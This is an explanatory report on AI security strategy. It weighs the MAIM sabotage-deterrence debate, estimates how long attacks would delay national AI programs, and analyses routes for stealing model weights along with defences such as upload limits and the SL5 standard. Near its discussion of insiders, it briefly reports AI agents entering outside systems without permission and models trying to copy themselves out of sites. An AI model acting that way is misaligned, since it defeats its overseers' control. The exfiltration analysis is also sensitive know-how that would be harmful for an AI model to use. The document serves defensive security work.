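| Setback to a national program | Disputed, from almost nothing to several years | What the country has left and what it can still build |

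A shutdown that seriously harms one company can be a small loss for its country. Suppose a site with 5 percent of a country's AI computing capacity shuts down for eight months, about as long as some of Amazon's sites in the Gulf had been down by late October 2026. The owner loses all of the site's output for that period, but the country's other sites keep working. The country therefore loses 5 percent of its output over the eight months, which equals about 12 days of its total output.

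A corrupted training run can set a country back by more than the time it takes to repeat the run. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had. The US government might then hesitate to trust the model with military work, and going back to an earlier checkpoint wouldn't help much if nobody knew which checkpoints were clean.

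### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Their argument has four steps:

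1. A state that alone had superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate every other state, so rivals would see its project as a threat to their survival.
2. Such a project needs large, expensive sites that are easy to damage and slow to replace.
3. Rivals therefore can sabotage the project, and will do so before it succeeds.
4. Since every state knows this, none of them dares to race for dominance.

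*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes the great powers' situation and recommends that governments make it more stable. Critics have disputed every step of this argument.

### Would a rival's lead look that dangerous?

The fear comes mainly from what *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. A country that started this a few months before its rivals could soon be far ahead of them. It might then invent new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, perhaps including some that disable a nuclear arsenal. Even its allies would have reason to worry, because its developers might lose control of the AI.

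In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a gap would open. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a leading model if it wanted to. They also expect nuclear forces to remain a credible deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a huge difference in capability.

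In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Discoveries would need years of testing and manufacturing before they gave anyone an advantage, so no state would suddenly be able to impose its will on others. But he concedes that leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as the truth. A government that wrongly expected a sudden leap might attack anyway.

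### How much could sabotage reach?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest sites are hard to put underground because they use so much hardware and give off so much heat. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that fixing these weaknesses would slow a developer down in the race. The months-long outages in the Gulf support their argument for single sites, but to stop a project, an attacker also has to keep it from continuing elsewhere.

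In *Refining MAIM*, part of a MIRI essay series that doesn't claim to speak for the whole institute, David Abecassis expects sabotage to slow an AI project rather than stop it. If a saboteur interferes with a training run, developers lose only the progress since the last clean checkpoint. Malicious software that destroys hardware has limits too. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have. An attack on AI chips would be limited because the chips are of several types and belong to several companies, and because an operator who notices the attack can turn off the power.

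Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its sites, move the training, spread it across more sites or put it in hardened buildings. These measures would take time and money, though, which might let a rival catch up.

MAIM also depends on how well developers protect themselves. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security has to be good enough to keep the models from terrorists and criminals, yet poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that protection can be a problem, and want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

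### Would a government know when to attack?

A government can count a rival's chips and data centers but may still not know how close the rival is to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less money and hardware than competing US models. A government could therefore attack a rival that was only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, or overlook a breakthrough that needed few chips. If it feared that its rival was about to strike, it would also be tempted to strike first.

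Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them because the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis had already called this reasoning circular, because a state needs the threat to obtain inspections but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He seems right about full inspections, although satellite images and ordinary espionage would give a state some information before any inspections began.

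The two sides also disagree about what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the moment when a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human help. Abecassis thinks this could be too late, because this recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond. Developers would also reach that point gradually, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

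They also argue that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals never defined "sufficiently," and no rival has tested the threat. But it is easier to be vague about an attack on the power grid, which everyone would notice, than about the automation of research inside a company.

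The same example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. If that threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter a cyberattack on a data center.

### Would the threat prevent a race?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND were among the first to criticize MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. He also thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

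Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They compare it to the campaign to stop Iran's nuclear program, which was meant to prevent a weapon rather than avenge its use. States would begin with mild sabotage and escalate only if the rival kept going, so the rival would have several chances to back down. They say this works even if the victim can't tell who is responsible. That may be true of the general risk of sabotage, but not of an attack that the victim mistakes for an accident.

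A state that takes the threat of sabotage seriously might race anyway. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it gains little by stopping. Abecassis adds that a delay matters little compared with a chance at world dominance. To deter such a state, an attacker would have to threaten targets outside AI, which makes a wider war more likely. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

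Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. It would make the riskiest methods less attractive, force an aggressive state to spend money on protection, and reveal that state's intentions. They want it to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Their position is more modest and more plausible than the claim that nobody will dare to race.

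Delaney has tried to put numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months, and then another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

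$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM can be unlikely overall even if each step is more likely than not.

### How fast lost capacity grows back

A country that is building data centers quickly also replaces them quickly. Suppose its computing capacity doubles every $T$ months. An attack destroys a fraction $f$ of it, and all planned construction continues. If capacity just before the attack counts as 1, the country has $2^{t/T} - f$ after $t$ months. It is back at its old level when this equals 1, so

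$$t = T \log_2(1 + f)$$

If a country's capacity doubles every nine months, it would need about five months to regain its old level after losing half, and about eight after losing 90 percent. Even a total loss would take only nine months to make up, because the country would build as much in that time as it had ever built. The nine-month figure is an assumption that lies between Epoch AI's doubling times for power and for computing capacity at the largest single sites, but national totals may grow at a different pace.

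Sabotage causes a shorter delay when the goal is more distant. If the country needs four times its present capacity to build the system its rival fears, it would normally get there in 18 months. If it lost 90 percent of its present capacity, it would need $9 \log_2(4.9)$, or 20.6 months, a delay of less than three months.

The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that construction continues as planned. Investors may not want to pay for buildings that an enemy has just bombed, and new buildings are useless without chips. If only a share $s$ of the planned new capacity arrives, the recovery time becomes $T \log_2(1 + f/s)$. The table gives the months needed to regain the old level under different assumptions, again with a nine-month doubling time:

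| After the attack | Half of capacity lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Construction continues as planned | 5 | 8 |
| Construction stops for six months, then resumes | 11 | 14 |
| Half of the planned new capacity arrives | 9 | 13 |
| A tenth of the planned new capacity arrives | 23 | 30 |
| Growth depends on what survived, and still doubles every nine months | 9 | 30 |

The effect of sabotage on new construction can matter more than the damage to existing capacity. Losing half of its capacity and nearly all new chips sets a country back much further than losing 90 percent of its capacity while chips keep arriving.

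The calculation also leaves out lost work and better methods. A training run needs computing power for weeks or months, so a country that has just regained its old capacity still has to make up the work it lost. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, a country that lost 90 percent of its computing power would be back at its old level of capability after about 6 months instead of 8. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so the loss would probably slow that progress too.

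### What a fuller model found

A 2026 model estimates how long attacks on computing capacity would delay the United States or China on the way to superintelligence. It combines a forecast of global computing capacity with estimates of each country's share and how that share is distributed among sites. It also forecasts how quickly research makes AI methods more efficient, which depends partly on how much computing power researchers have. The delay is how much later a country reaches a chosen level of AI with the attack than without it.

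The model has three groups of scenarios:

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centers or the chip supply | Destroying 50 to 90% of present capacity has very little effect. Cutting off the chip supply has a peak effect nearly ten times as large |
| Medium | Both | The longest possible delay is not much greater, but the attack also works later in AI development |
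| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new capacity every month | By far the strongest effect |

As in the simple calculation, destroying data centers alone causes little delay because each year's construction exceeds the last. An attack on the chip supply causes the most delay early, when a country has yet to build most of the capacity it will need. Closer to superintelligence, the country already has most of the necessary chips. But an early attack would also be the hardest to justify, because that is when there is the least evidence that the country's AI is dangerous.

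In the scenarios, no attack during the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. The overall estimate for extensive attacks at any stage is a delay of roughly one to five years.

A government could shorten the delay by pooling the surviving chips. In the model, it gives 90 percent of them to the leading developer, to be used only for AI research. Suppose that developer had 20 percent of the country's capacity before an attack that destroyed half of everything. Pooling would give it 45 percent of the country's original capacity, more than twice what it had before the attack. The attacker would have to destroy 78 percent of the country's capacity to leave the developer no better off. In the model, pooling almost cancels the delay from a medium attack, and after an attack on the chip supply alone, the leading developer can end up with more computing power than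 it would have had without the attack.

### What would change the result

The model assumes that the country under attack is determined to keep racing and that its government pays for new data centers if private investors won't. A country that hesitated would lose more time. The three-year limit also depends on AI systems speeding up AI research toward the end. Without that speedup, the country would rely more on its chips, and the same attack would delay it longer.

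On the other hand, the model may make the attacks look too easy. Even a limited campaign would involve several dozen sites, and destroying one might take several strikes. A campaign would be especially hard for China, which has fewer ways to strike at a distance and would have to destroy far more capacity. In the model, China has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, falling to 9 percent by the time of the attack. China also relies heavily on foreign chips, so attacking the chip supply would hurt its own AI development.

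The model covers only computing capacity, so it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve through cyberattacks, economic sanctions or the loss of key researchers. It also combines several uncertain forecasts, and there has never been a real campaign against a country's AI industry to compare it with. I would put more trust in its explanation of why capacity recovers than in any specific estimate of the delay.

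The time an attacker gains may also be less useful than it seems. A country that has just lost its data centers would probably move AI development into secret, protected facilities under military control. Its rivals would then know less about its progress, and it would have little reason to spend the extra time on safety.

### Are national programs as fragile as training runs?

A country's data centers can work independently, whereas the chips in a training run have to wait for one another. If one of twenty equal sites burns down, the other nineteen can keep working, and the country loses a twentieth of its capacity until it builds more. The frequent failures within a cluster are therefore very weak evidence about how easily an attacker could set back a whole country.

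A national program is more fragile if its sites share something they can't quickly replace, above all the supply of new chips, or if only one site can train the most advanced models. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its whole AI industry more resilient instead of relying on threats.

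Even a short delay could decide which of two countries reaches superintelligence first if they are only a few months apart, but it wouldn't keep the slower one from getting there. To prevent that, the attacker would have to destroy new capacity as fast as the country built it. If planned construction doubles capacity every nine months, it adds about 8 percent of today's capacity in the first month and about 50 percent per month two years later. The attacker would then have to destroy about six times as much each month as at the start, while the country would have strong reasons to hide and protect its sites.

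## Does this fragility also make theft easier?

A state that can delay a rival's AI program only briefly may prefer to copy it. Frequent breakdowns could make this easier, because each one can create extra copies of the model, bring repair staff to the machines or lead engineers to take shortcuts. Most of this is inference. In the best-documented cases of theft from AI developers, employees took documents or allegedly tried to record conversations, which did not depend on a cluster failing.

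### How breakdowns could expose the model

There seems to be no public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights because a cluster broke down. For most possible routes, the evidence shows at most that an opportunity for theft exists.

Checkpoints are the most obvious way this fragility could make theft easier. Developers save them because runs fail, and each one contains the weights. At 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with two trillion weights takes up 28 terabytes. A developer that saved one every 33 minutes, as often as Meta does, would write about 1,200 terabytes a day, so one extra copy of the weights would be a tiny part of the cluster's internal traffic. The copy would stand out much more where data leaves the site, because few checkpoints need to leave.

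Saving checkpoints more often doesn't have to mean keeping more copies, since developers can delete old ones. But *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that existing security standards don't yet define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data.

Repairs bring people to the machines. At the failure rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 22 hardware interruptions a day, or about 8,000 a year. Software can fix some of these interruptions, but technicians still have to visit often. Some of those technicians work for suppliers or for the company that owns the building.

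Outsiders' access is already in dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies would cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, requires partner companies to keep systems separate, log access and guard against insiders. But it excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. It is unclear whether that exclusion applies to a technician who can open the machines but has no password. Frequent repairs probably make this problem somewhat worse, though it would exist even if the machines never failed.

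When a part is replaced, any data still stored on it leaves with it. Memory on the chips loses its contents without power, so drives matter more, but a single drive from a training server would rarely hold a usable model. In Meta's largest test, each replica of the model was spread across 8,192 GPUs in about 1,000 servers, so each server held about a thousandth of the weights. Servers that run a finished model for users hold it in far fewer pieces.

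Anthropic lists the secure destruction of storage media among its measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, calls for safeguards against tampering throughout a part's life, from design to disposal. Both take the risk seriously, but neither describes a theft of this kind.

Operators also collect detailed monitoring data to find broken parts quickly. ByteDance's Mycroft, for example, follows the progress of every data transfer. An outsider could use such records to work out how a company divides a model among its chips. According to IAPS, weights could also leave a site through the management networks that operators use to supervise and repair servers.

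Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was recently convicted of stealing documents about the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Fragility makes this knowledge more valuable, because a competitor without it loses more training time to failures.

The largest training runs are spread across several buildings because they no longer fit into one, and recovering from failures adds traffic to the links between them. When one of Meta's replicas returns after a failure, it copies the weights from the others, and if those are in another building, a full copy of the model crosses the link. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. They leave open whether even this would stop a state from reading long-distance traffic. Experts are concerned about this kind of theft, but there is no known case of it.

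Pressure to restart quickly could also make theft easier, but this route has the least evidence. If every ten-minute stop costs about $60,000, an engineer might skip a review or leave temporary access open for next time. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them, but it didn't say what had caused them. People also rarely have to step in when recovery is automatic, as in Meta's Llama 3 run.

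### How long it takes to send the weights

Defenders have one large advantage. RAND calls the weights the crown jewels of an AI developer's work, but they are very heavy jewels, and in a well-run company they sit in few places. The time it takes to send them over a network is

$$t = \frac{8\,P\,b}{r}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, $b$ the number of bytes per weight, and $r$ the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. Two trillion weights at one byte each make a file of 2 terabytes.

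| Outgoing speed | Data per day | Time to send the weights (2 TB) | Time to send a full checkpoint (28 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 10.8 TB | 4.4 hours | 2.6 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.1 TB | 1.9 days | 26 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 GB | 18.5 days | 8.5 months |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 GB | 185 days | 7 years |

A thief can use the model with only the weights, and needs the full checkpoint only to continue the training run properly. Some frontier models may also be smaller than the one in the example. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts frontier weights at hundreds of gigabytes or more, and a 500-gigabyte file would take a quarter of the time.

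A slow transfer gives the defender more time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model in which the chance of detection is the same every day. If that chance is $p$, a transfer that takes $t$ days stays hidden with probability

$$(1-p)^t$$

With a 1 percent chance of detection per day, a transfer that takes 18.5 days would finish undetected 83 percent of the time, and one that takes 185 days only 16 percent of the time. The 1 percent is an assumption, and a developer that watches its outgoing traffic closely should have a much higher daily chance of detecting the transfer.

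Compression reduces this advantage. Brown and colleagues report that a thief could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, which could shorten a theft from months to days. Those figures are relative to the usual two bytes per weight, so the 185 days in the example above would become between 4 and 23 days. Their main experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress, but nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

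### Limits on outgoing data

The developer can choose the speed in that table. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposes capping the total amount of data that servers can send out, so that even an intruder who fully controls them can't remove the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic reasoning, which is that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

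Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attack. They add that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Otherwise, the developer needs other protection.

A training cluster meets this condition easily. It moves a lot of data internally, but during a run it sends out little except measurements and an occasional backup. A site that answers users' questions is harder to protect. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes. Sixty-seven million such users would receive 2 terabytes a day, so a cap high enough to let their answers through would also let the weights through in a day. However, the thief would have to use all of that capacity, and millions of users would complain that they were getting no answers.

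*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers so that the cap can be lower. The most capable models would answer short questions from a weaker model instead of sending full text, and the weaker model would write the reply for the user. The plan relies on text being easier to compress than weights, and that advantage shrinks if Brown and colleagues' results hold for large models.

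Anthropic has described its use of such limits in more detail than any other developer. In May 2025 it called its limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected them to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet. The work had already helped by forcing the company to find out which data was leaving its systems and why.

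Network limits can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. To prevent that, Anthropic relies partly on requiring employees to give a reason and get a second person's approval each time they need access to the weights. The permission expires automatically.

### Why the limits don't protect ideas

Algorithmic secrets are much smaller than model weights. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the lead author of the SL5 draft, says they can be just a couple of lines of code, which makes them harder to protect than weights. Twenty lines of 50 characters come to 1,000 bytes, which is one two-billionth of the example model and would take 8 milliseconds to transfer under the strictest limit in the table. No developer could do any work under a cap low enough to stop that transfer.

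A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are out of date within months. A stolen training method can improve every later model, though only if the thief has enough chips to train one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, covers the theft of such methods.

A competitor can also learn from a model without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's answers, a method called distillation. Rozen and Vicens (2026) report in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* that US law enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese companies of doing this to American developers. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation, because the answers are what the developer sells. The reliability of the cluster that trained the original model makes no difference to distillation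 either. Brown and colleagues note that models copied this way are usually much weaker than the original.

### Cases in court

In the clearest case, a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). He took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents describing Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its networking technology and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. An FBI official called his conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage.

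Ding was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies at the time, and he later founded his own. In his application to a Chinese government program for overseas experts, he wrote that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure at an international level. As plain text, 2,000 pages would be about 6 megabytes, which would take less than a minute to transfer even with a limit of 1 megabit per second.

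The other two cases have not led to convictions. In February 2026, a grand jury indicted three engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google* reports that the files concerned processor security and cryptography, and that some allegedly went to Iran. The engineers worked on mobile processors, so the case is only loosely related to AI training. But it shows another limit of network controls, because some of the material was allegedly taken by photographing computer screens. Google's security systems had flagged one of the engineers in 2023, and the company had revoked her access.

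In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. The company found the device, informed the FBI and fired him. It told AP that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*). Executives used the room to discuss research, products and dealings with government agencies, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The authorities have not publicly established that a foreign government was involved or received any recordings. A court later ordered him to stay in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*), but the charges remain unproven.

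All of these people were employees, and they took or allegedly wanted knowledge. That fits the idea that secrets are easier to steal than weights, but it is weak evidence of how often each kind of theft happens, because court cases only involve thieves who were caught. If a foreign intelligence service copied weights over a network, there might be nobody to arrest, and the developer might not disclose the theft.

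Possible insiders include the AI model itself, since developers' own AI agents got into outside systems without permission in several incidents in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to copy themselves out of a site as a separate insider threat, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for that threat.

### Claims that nobody can check

Harris and Harris make the much stronger claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. In their earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

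The insiders may be right that spying is probable, but their joke doesn't document a theft, and Harris and Harris give no date, model or company for any stolen weights. They do list serious public incidents. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and others obtained a key that opened encrypted customer data on Microsoft's servers. These incidents show that China's hackers try and can succeed against a very large company, but none involved the weights of a frontier model.

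Perrigo also relays a second-hand account from the Harris brothers that attackers stole intellectual property from a leading company's AI data center. He reports that a former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that would have let someone steal weights, one of which had gone unfixed for months after an employee reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated and did not reflect its current security.

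In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were between the second and third of RAND's five security levels. Only the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by a very capable state. She based the estimate on her own contact with the companies, and they may have improved since. If she was right, a determined intelligence service could probably have stolen a model from most of them at that time, though that doesn't show whether one did.

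### Copying first and sabotaging later

A state can avoid the conflict between theft and sabotage by stealing first and sabotaging afterward. National security professionals described this sequence to Harris and Harris as a real possibility. In their scenario, China notices that an American developer is close to superintelligence and copies what it needs. China then secretly disrupts the developer's further work and gives the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish.

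Theft can also make sabotage more effective. Thiergart warns that a company that has lost its algorithmic secrets is vulnerable to better-informed attacks. Documents like the ones Ding took explain what a cluster depends on, so they would help a saboteur as well as a competitor. Nothing in the reports of his case suggests that anyone used them for sabotage.

The plan has weaknesses, however. Sabotage may alert the developer to the intruder, and the state would then lose its view of the developer's later work. The state also needs enough chips to finish the work itself. The developer still has its own copy of whatever the state stole, so it can continue after repairing the damage. A state that can reliably copy each new model might do better to forgo sabotage and keep copying.

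Theft probably reduces a state's reasons for sabotage more than it adds to them, unless the two sides are very close and AI systems have begun to do most AI research themselves. Thiergart thinks a setback at that point could decide the race, but she also says nobody knows whether it would have to last days, weeks or months.

A developer that discovers a theft can't assume the intruder only copied the weights, because someone who could read them may also have been able to change code or training data. If the break-in happened three months before anyone noticed, every checkpoint since then is suspect until checked, and the developer could lose far more training time than it lost to the breakdowns.

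## What can laboratories do, and where do the defences conflict?

A laboratory that recovers from dozens of breakdowns a day is already well prepared for a small attack. Its standby machines, checkpoints, replicas and monitoring software work just as well when someone breaks a part on purpose. But engineers design these defences for independent failures, and an attacker can make many parts fail at once.

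### Random failures and chosen ones

Meta's largest test had twelve replicas. If a failure occurs somewhere in the cluster every 18 minutes, each replica fails about every 216 minutes. With ten minutes per recovery, each replica is down a little under 5 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all twelve are down at a given moment is less than one in ten quadrillion.

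Now suppose that all twelve share a power supply that fails for one hour a year. The chance that everything is down at a given moment rises to about one in 8,760, more than a trillion times higher. In general,

$$P = q + (1-q)\,p^n$$

where $n$ is the number of replicas, $p$ the share of time that a replica is down through a fault of its own, and $q$ the share of time that a common cause stops all of them. A thirteenth replica would make $p^n$ about twenty times smaller but wouldn't change $q$ at all.

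An attacker will look for whatever determines $q$, and can also wait for a bad moment, such as a day when the standby machines are already in use. The common cause can be electrical, but it can also be a program that runs on every replica or an account with permission to delete every checkpoint. To prepare for sabotage, a laboratory therefore has to find out what its backups have in common and separate them, which takes more thought than buying another spare.

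Quick recovery can also destroy evidence, because software that automatically resets a failed server and returns it to work may erase traces of an intruder. A laboratory could set aside a random sample of failed servers for inspection, at little cost. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for recovery software that can work around faulty hardware without weakening security. It adds that the speed and complexity of these clusters make unusual activity hard to spot.

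### RAND's five levels, and what SL5 asks for

RAND published five security levels in 2024, each matched to a type of attacker. It had interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop attackers who fall between amateurs and organized criminals. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 should stop those states' top-priority operations.

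These levels cover only the theft of weights. RAND deliberately left out attacks that alter a model or make it unavailable, so a site that met the original SL5 could still lose a year to one fire. RAND has since created a similar scale for algorithmic secrets and identified 44 possible ways to attack them.

The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 goes further. Thiergart and colleagues want to keep models and research secret, but also unaltered and available. They have in mind an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their main requirements are:

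- an internal network with no connection to the outside world (an air gap), and within it still more isolated areas, called weight enclaves, for the systems that use the weights
- a ban on running any program in an enclave until someone has tested it and signed it cryptographically
- shielded rooms with interlocking doors and no wireless devices
- at least two people with the highest clearance in those rooms at all times, and a constant escort for everyone else, including suppliers' technicians
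- chips that protect the model even if an intruder controls the server around them
- a separate holding area where outside data stays until it has passed screening for poisoned content

Nobody can fully meet some of these requirements yet. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best screening methods don't stop a sophisticated attacker. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

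The draft includes only measures that take years to prepare, so a laboratory that followed all of it would still need many other controls to reach SL5. The group behind it wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, starting in 2028 or 2029.

Anthropic's progress gives some idea of how far laboratories still have to go. In early 2026, the company planned a small-scale test of how its staff would work under extreme security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that it moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September to free up people for more immediate improvements. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and used them mainly to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, but its update gives no figure. It had not concentrated on physical security to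 match. It had begun to introduce some of the necessary controls in its real systems and planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic thinks AI systems could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a laboratory approaching that capability. But Anthropic's deadline for broadly strengthening its security is July 2027, and the SL5 group is aiming for 2028 or 2029. If these dates hold, the strongest protection will arrive a year or more after the models it is meant to protect.

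### Why a training site is harder to isolate

The easiest site to isolate is one that only runs a finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for such a site, intended to meet SL5. The design divides the site into strictly separate parts, so that an intruder in one can't easily get into the next. Some of the links between them are data diodes, devices that physically carry data in only one direction. For example, a protected area could send out status reports through a diode, but no one could send commands back through it.

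The most sensitive components would undergo formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or circuit follows its specification for every possible input. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. Such proofs are very difficult for large systems, so RAND would keep the components small and leave out unneeded features. Even a correct proof doesn't rule out problems that the specification fails to cover.

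RAND says operators could build these sites today from proven technologies. But it also recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so the claim is better supported for the individual parts than for a complete site. Such a site would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted access, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it won't suit most other uses. The design protects the model from theft and manipulation, but isolation doesn't prevent a site from losing its power supply.

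Keeping software unchanged is a much bigger problem in training. At the failure rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have about two interruptions a day from software bugs. Under the draft SL5 standard, engineers would have to reproduce the problem elsewhere, test the new code and sign it before it entered the enclave, instead of trying out a fix on the running system. Researchers also adjust their methods and bring in new data, and every change is a possible way in for an attacker.

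Training across distant sites is an even harder problem. The draft confines each weight enclave to a single facility and requires any transfer above the limit on outgoing data to travel on encrypted drives. For a model with two trillion weights, a gradient at two bytes per weight takes up 4 terabytes. With 20-second steps, a synchronous run exchanges gradients 4,320 times a day, whereas a courier might manage one exchange a day. Over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, one exchange would take 37 days. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training at several distant sites may be impossible under this rule. They speculate that the sites could use a kind of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model's successful attempts) that exchanges updates only once a day.

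Slower repairs are a smaller problem than they seem. If $\lambda$ servers break each day and a repair takes $D$ days, the laboratory needs about

$$S = \lambda D$$

spare servers to keep the cluster at full size. Even if each of the 22 or so daily hardware interruptions on 100,000 GPUs puts a server out of service, and escorted technicians take a week to repair it, the laboratory needs only about 154 spares, or 1.2 percent of its 12,500 servers. It can afford to be strict about who enters the building. But this works only for equipment that is small and easy to replace, which transformers and large cooling units are not.

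### Protecting the site and the run

The systems that control power and cooling need their own protection. An operator can separate them from the company's other networks, restrict suppliers' remote access, and install automatic cutoffs that no command can override. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attacks on these systems could interrupt training, but leave the subject to a separate project. The draft SL5 standard is also unfinished on this subject. Its list of unresolved problems, *Open Questions*, includes how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several protected areas share.

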